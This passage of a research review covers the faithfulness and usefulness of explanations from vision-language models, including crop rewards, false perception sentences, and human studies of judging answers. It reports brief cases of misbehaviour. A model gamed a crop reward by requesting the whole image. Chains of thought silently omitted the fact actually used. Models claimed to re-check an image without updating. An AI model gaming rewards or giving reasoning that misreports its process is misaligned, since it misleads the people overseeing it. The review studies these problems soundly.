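DeepEyes answered 89.0% of the V\* Bench questions correctly, but its crops were sufficient in only 59.4% of the cases that Liu and colleagues scored. More than a quarter of the answers must therefore have been right even though the crop was insufficient. Many of these were probably answers to questions about the relative positions of two objects, for which only 19.4% of DeepEyes' crops were sufficient. A tight close-up of one object can't show where it is relative to another. The model may have identified the objects from the crop and judged their positions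 from the full image, which is reasonable, but then the crops don't fully explain the answer.

To improve the crops, Liu and colleagues added a reward for them during reinforcement learning. Sufficiency alone would have been a poor target, because a model can satisfy it by "cropping" the entire picture. They therefore multiplied it by a term that favours small crops:

$$
r=r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{format}}+0.5\,r_s\,r_m,\qquad
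r_m=\frac{\text{average crop size over the attempts}}{\text{crop size in this attempt}}
$$

Here $r_s$ is 1 if a judge model answers correctly from the crops alone and 0 otherwise. Size is the number of pieces of image data that the crops add to the model's input. The maximum value of $r_m$ is 2. Suppose the attempts at one question average 400 pieces. A sufficient crop of 200 pieces gets an extra 1.0, a sufficient crop of 800 gets an extra 0.25, and an insufficient crop gets nothing extra, however small it is.

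The size term was necessary because without it, the model learned to request the whole image twice per question. Rewarding the model for zooming in without checking what the crops showed did more harm, leaving only 7.9% of crops sufficient on V\* Bench, compared with 28.8% when the reward covered only the answer and its format, and 75.9% with the full reward.

The version that requested the whole image also shows a limit of the sufficiency score. GPT-4o answered only 58.1% of the V\* Bench questions correctly from the whole image, even though that image contains all the visible evidence. A crop scored "insufficient" may therefore contain the evidence in a form that the judge fails to read, much as MoCA's text-only reader failed on some descriptions that people considered sufficient.

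The reward clearly produced better crops, but it is less clear that the model's answers came to depend on them more. On V\* Bench, the effect of replacing crops rose from 1.64 points with Pixel-Reasoner, the closest baseline, to 3.66 points, which was statistically significant. But the effect of corrupting the text also rose, from 8.20 to 17.80 points, so the crops still had about a fifth of the effect of the text. On HR-Bench, the overall effect of replacing crops remained too small to be statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between either score and accuracy, and recommend better crops mainly because people can inspect them.

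### False statements in the reasoning

Uppaal and colleagues ask whether the visual statements in a chain of thought are true. They call this "visual faithfulness", but it corresponds to truth among the four questions about the shop front. A judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, first describes the image and then labels each sentence of the chain as perception, which refers to the image, or reasoning, which builds on earlier statements. It then marks each perception sentence as true or false to the image. The main measure is

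$$
\text{Unfaithful perception rate}=\frac{\text{false perception sentences}}{\text{all perception sentences}}
$$

The table shows the results for ThinkLite-VL, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, before and after a correction procedure.

| Test | False perception sentences | After correction | Correct answers | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
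| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |

MMVP had both the smallest share of false statements and the lowest accuracy. A chain can describe a picture correctly and still lead to the wrong answer if its reasoning is mistaken or it misses the detail that matters.

In the correction procedure, another model looks for the first false perception sentence. ThinkLite-VL then rewrites that sentence, trying up to three times, and continues from there. Of 5,532 sentences that needed rewriting, 2,217 (40%) were still false after the third attempt. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that ThinkLite-VL lacked the visual knowledge to describe those details correctly. Repeated attempts therefore don't always correct an error, and the same is true when a reasoner repeats a question to an observer.

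The improvement depends on a better model doing the checking. On MMVP, the rate fell from 8.4% to only 6.5% when ThinkLite-VL checked its own sentences, but to 1.7% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them. Some of that difference may come from the two models making similar judgements, since the final judge was another Claude model. The judge's counts of false sentences also correlated only moderately with human counts (0.69).

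Correcting a chain of thought doesn't necessarily make the model rely on it more. Answer accuracy rose on all three tests, which suggests that the corrections affected some answers. But for another model, OpenVLThinker, the rate of false sentences on MMVP fell from 11.8% to 2.3% while answer accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.7%.

Lyu and colleagues found other signs that the written reasoning can fail to account for the answer. In a sample of the models' output, more than half of the cases in which a model recovered from the false statement involved using the true fact without mentioning the false one. The final answer was also right in 742 (25%) of the 2,914 cases in which the reasoning settled on the false answer.

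Moving the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's message also changed the recovery rate, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. On everyday scenes, Kimi-VL-A3B's rate rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%. An observer's reply is neither the reasoner's own text nor the user's, so we cannot predict from these rates how a reasoner would treat a false reply.

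### The three explanations side by side

The table applies the four questions about the shop front to each kind of explanation. "Experiment" means someone measured the result for that kind of explanation, and "design" means the result follows only from how the system works. For a single model, origin includes how it arrived at its answer.

| Question | Post-hoc rationale | Single model's chain of thought | Transcript under a text bottleneck |
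|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Design: not guaranteed | Experiment: 8.4% to 22.0% of ThinkLite-VL's perception sentences were false (Uppaal and colleagues) | Experiment: about a third of BLIP-2's replies were wrong in 2023 (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Completeness | Design: not guaranteed, because the answer comes directly from the image | Experiment: often incomplete, since chains omit cues that changed the answer (Balasubramanian and colleagues; Rahimiakbar and colleagues) | Design: complete for what the reasoner learned about the image |
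| Use | Design: no, because the answer comes first | Experiment: false text often changes the answer, wrong crops rarely do (Lyu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | Design: the image can affect the answer only through the transcript, but the reasoner may not use it |
| Origin | Experiment: the answer and the rationale often draw on the input differently (Parcalabescu and Frank) | Experiment: only partly, since many corrections are silent (Lyu and colleagues) | Experiment: no, since mirage answers can read like real descriptions (Asadi and colleagues) |

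The transcript's clearest advantages are completeness and use, and the case for both rests only on how the system is designed. The design is enough to establish completeness, but use has to be tested. The best experimental support so far comes from Radhakrishnan and colleagues' work on text-only sub-questions.

The accuracy percentages for chains of thought and transcripts can't be compared, because they are based on different models, images and definitions of an error. Nothing in the question-and-answer design makes an observer's reply more likely to be true than a sentence in a chain of thought, since a vision-language model produces both.

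None of these studies compares all three explanations on the same questions. Parcalabescu and Frank compare rationales with chains of thought, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues compare chains with sub-questions but use no images. A fair comparison could use one vision-language model throughout. The model would write a rationale in one run and a chain of thought in another. In a third, one copy would be the observer and a second copy, which doesn't receive the image, would be the reasoner. A tester could then put a misleading mark on the bakery's door and count how often each explanation mentions it. The tester could also run the same corruption test on the chain and the transcript and compare how many answers change.

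## What a human reader can do with the transcript

A person might read a transcript to find which step went wrong, to decide whether to believe the answer, or to predict what the system would answer about another picture. To find a false reply, the reader has to check the replies against the picture. Someone deciding whether to believe the answer may not be able to see the picture, for example a blind person asking whether a bakery is open. Predicting the answer for another picture requires knowing how the system behaves across many pictures, and a transcript covers only one.

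No published study appears to have given people transcripts from a reasoner and observer and measured how well they did any of these things. ChatCaptioner's evaluators read whole conversations alongside the images, but that audit measured the models' errors, not the evaluators' skill at finding them. *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a workshop game in which one player watched a video and read a description of it aloud, and a blindfolded partner answered a question about it. The partner was in much the same position as a reasoner. *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the number of participants at eight, which is too few to measure an effect. The best evidence therefore comes from studies of other kinds of explanation.

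### Finding the step that went wrong

The IdealGPT paper claims that the system's faults are "straightforward to pinpoint" but doesn't test this with readers. The researchers did find one fault themselves. On 500 questions, IdealGPT scored 55.8% with BLIP-2's captions, 51.2% with LLaVA's and 48.4% with MiniGPT4's. The researchers read many of the captions and found that LLaVA's and MiniGPT4's were longer and more informative but contained more mistakes, which tended to mislead the questioner and reasoner. This supports the claim for people who, like them, have the images and can rerun the system with different captions.

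A reader without the image can notice only that replies conflict or that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In one of IdealGPT's examples, the question is whether two people are dating. The first round is inconclusive. In the second, the vision model's replies describe sad expressions and distant body language, and the language model gives a confident answer. If both replies were false, they would still be consistent with each other, and nothing in the text would lead a reader to doubt them.

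Having the image helps people find errors, but they still miss some. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each, with an image, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had edited some of the reasoning to add one kind of error, and they asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical mistake.

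| Error in the reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step or detail | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

About a third of readers missed an invented detail even with the picture. Without it they would probably miss many more, though they could still find a contradiction by reading the text. Readers had the most trouble noticing omitted details, such as the card about the family wedding in the bakery's window. The participants gave a quick yes or no, so someone paid to check every line would presumably do better.

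A second model with access to the image could do some of the checking. When Park and colleagues repeated the task five times per example with a model as the checker, it detected contradictions 100% of the time, invented details 95.6% of the time, and missing details only 28.4% of the time. Prompting it specifically about omissions raised their detection rate to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half of the error-free examples.

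### Deciding whether to believe the answer

A reader can make two mistakes here: accepting a wrong answer, which researchers call over-reliance, and rejecting a right one. Measuring only the first would make a reader who rejects everything look perfect. A simple measure that includes both is

$$
D=\frac{\text{wrong answers rejected}}{\text{all wrong answers}}-\frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{all right answers}}
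$$

It is zero for someone who rejects right and wrong answers equally often, and 100 points for someone who always judges correctly.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied readers who couldn't see the image. Each participant received ten questions with a vision-language model's answers, five right and five wrong, and judged each answer correct or incorrect or said they were unsure. Thirty people took part in each condition. The explanations were post-hoc rationales. The table gives results for A-OKVQA, with the rejection rates for wrong answers calculated from the published figures.

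| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 29.3% | 14.0% | 15.3 |
| Explanation and a random score | 33.3% | 18.0% | 15.3 |
| Explanation and a list of checked details | 44.0% | 11.3% | 32.7 |
| Explanation and a quality score | 46.0% | 8.7% | 37.3 |

With only the explanation, readers accepted 60.7% of the wrong answers. A random number presented as the AI's confidence made them more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike, so it didn't help them tell the two apart. The real quality score did. It is the product of two fractions:

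$$
\text{Score}=\frac{\text{details confirmed in the image}}{\text{details checked}}\times\frac{P(\text{explanation supports the given answer})}{\sum_{j}P(\text{explanation supports answer }j)}
$$

For the first fraction, GPT-4o turns the visual details in the explanation into yes/no questions and answers each one from the image. For the second, GPT-4o blanks out any mention of the answers, and another model then estimates how strongly the explanation supports each possible answer. If an explanation for the bakery mentions an OPEN sign, lights and a person, and GPT-4o confirms only the lights and the person, the first fraction is 2/3. If the text supports "yes" nine times as strongly as "no", the second is 0.9, and the score is their product, 0.6.

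The first part of this procedure is also a series of questions to an observer. It helped because a second model checked the explanation against the picture, and expert annotators judged 95.0% of that model's answers in a sample to be correct. An IMMO-style transcript has no such check, because all the replies come from the same observer.

In a follow-up study by He and colleagues, explanations made people much more willing to judge answers, but did not consistently make their judgements more accurate. Participants judged each answer alone, then with its explanation, before any score was added. In one group, the share of "unsure" judgements fell from 65.3% to 19.0%, while accuracy on the rest fell slightly, from 67.3% to 63.4%. As a result, correct judgements rose from about 23% of the total to 51%, and mistaken ones from 11% to 30%. Across all nine groups, accuracy on the answers that people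 felt able to judge rose in five and fell in four.

The closest comparison of different kinds of explanation used text-only problems. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems that most of the participants couldn't solve. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants, and each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

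| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 6.2 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 42.0% | 26.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that reasoning traces are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments for and against an answer improve people's judgement. Readers of the full trace accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so by $D$ the trace did as well as the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments were better at exposing wrong answers, but each rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

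Participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. In 83.0% of cases, they said the post-hoc rationale helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace, even though a different model had written the rationale after the answer was fixed. People asked which explanation was most helpful might therefore choose a rationale over a transcript for reasons unrelated to how the system works.

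Conflicting replies may be the most useful part of a transcript for a reader without the image. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025; not the team behind CoQAH) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so the effect may partly reflect those three questions.

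### When the reader has the picture

People may not be able to interpret some pictures with confidence, such as medical images. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to assess AI suggestions about chest X-rays. Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a written explanation, a heat map of the regions that influenced the model, or both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

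Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map. They still ranked the text-only system highest on average.

Radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but the written explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. True statements can make a wrong conclusion more convincing. A reader who finds every line of the bakery transcript accurate may become more confident that the shop is open, even though the card in the window shows that it is closed.

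The benefit of combining text with a heat map suggests that a transcript might be more useful if each reply pointed to a region of the photograph. But these regions can also mislead readers. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people tended to expect a right answer when a model's attention map highlighted a relevant part of the image.

Clear steps don't guarantee that a reader can tell whether a model's answer is right. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018), Hu, Andreas and colleagues showed people the steps a visual question answering model took, with the relevant words and image regions highlighted. They hid the final answer and asked people to predict whether it would be right. The model was right half the time. One version had learned to copy steps supplied by experts, and the other had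 worked out its own. People rated the first version clearer (3.47 against 3.33 out of 4) but predicted its success less accurately (54.5% against 62.5%). Each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference may be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that the first version produced steps that looked intuitive but weren't how it solved the problem. IMMO's practice dialogues also came from human rationales, so its questions could have the same weakness.

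### Predicting the answer for another picture

If someone replaced the bakery's OPEN sign with a CLOSED one, a reader of the original transcript would probably predict that the answer would change to "no". The answer changes only if the observer reports the new sign and the reasoner gives it enough weight, and the original transcript doesn't show how often either happens. If the observer reports the sign 80% of the time and the reasoner then changes its answer 18% of the time, as in the invented corruption test, the answer changes in only about 14% of cases.

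People can learn a model's habits from experience. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues had 280 workers predict how a model would do on new images. Each worker saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 50 practice images and 50 test images. Some workers guessed the model's exact answer. They were right 21.3% of the time without feedback during practice and 51.1% with it. Always choosing the model's most common answer to that question would have scored 31.4%. Other workers predicted whether the model would be right, and feedback raised their accuracy by 13.1 percentage points.

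The explanations, which were confidence bars and maps of important image regions, made no statistically significant difference to either task, with or without feedback. A written conversation could still help, since it is a different kind of explanation and the model tested dates from 2016. But the result suggests that a reader would learn more from 50 past transcripts with their outcomes than from studying one closely.

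A system's statements that it is checking the image are also poor guides to what it will do. Lyu and colleagues cite the VisualSwap experiment, which changes the image partway through a single model's reasoning. Models wrote that they were looking again but did not update their conclusions.

### Longer conversations

Extra rounds can improve the answer. On the same 500 questions, IdealGPT's accuracy was 49.2% with a limit of one round, 53.2% with two and 55.8% with four. They also give the reader more to check. If each reply is true with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the chance that a transcript of $n$ replies contains at least one false reply is

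$$
1-p^n
$$

If each of the vision model's replies is correct with probability $p=0.95$, independently of the others, the chance that a transcript contains at least one false reply is 14% for three replies and 40% for ten. Real errors are not independent, because the vision model can repeat a mistake. Fewer transcripts would then contain a false reply, but those that did would often contain several that agree with each other.

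Checking also takes time. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study spent 42.8 seconds per X-ray with a written explanation and 36.0 seconds without one. At 238 words a minute, the average reading speed that He and colleagues used, a 300-word transcript takes about 76 seconds to read, not counting the time needed to compare it with the picture.

If a system can stop early, a long transcript can warn the reader that the question was hard. IdealGPT continues only when its reasoner's output indicates uncertainty, and it averaged 1.8 rounds with a limit of four, so a long transcript probably means a harder question. Length doesn't indicate difficulty in IMMO, where the number of turns is fixed.

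### A study that would measure usefulness

A direct test would use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, chosen from one reasoner and observer pair's answers to several hundred questions. Each reader would see the chosen answers with the transcripts, with post-hoc rationales, or with no explanation. The observer could write each rationale after receiving the photograph, the question and the final answer. Half of the readers in each group would also see the photographs, which makes six conditions. All six would use the same answers, and the transcripts and rationales should be similar in length.

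The main results would be how often readers reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, with "unsure" as a separate option. The wrong answers should include some with false replies that conflict and some with false replies that agree. If IdealGPT's claim depends on seeing the image, the transcript should help readers who can't see the image mainly when the false replies conflict.

Such a study would need to be larger than the existing ones. Suppose readers reject 40% of wrong answers with a rationale and 50% with a transcript. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about

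$$
\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.5\times0.5)}{0.1^2}\approx 384
$$

judgements of wrong answers per condition. At five per reader, that is 77 readers per condition, or 462 in total. The true requirement is higher, because judgements by the same person tend to be alike.

Readers who reject an answer could also mark the line they blame, and the researchers would then correct that line and rerun the reasoner. The reader has found the fault if the correction makes the answer right more often than rerunning the reasoner without edits does. To test whether readers can predict the system's answers, the researchers could describe a change to the photograph, such as a different sign on the door, ask readers what the system will now answer, and then run it on the edited picture.

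Some of the readers who get the transcript without the photograph should be blind or have low vision. He and colleagues designed their scores partly for such users but recruited from a general pool of online workers, and they list testing with blind and low-vision people as future work. People who regularly rely on descriptions may question a transcript differently from sighted people who temporarily can't see a picture.
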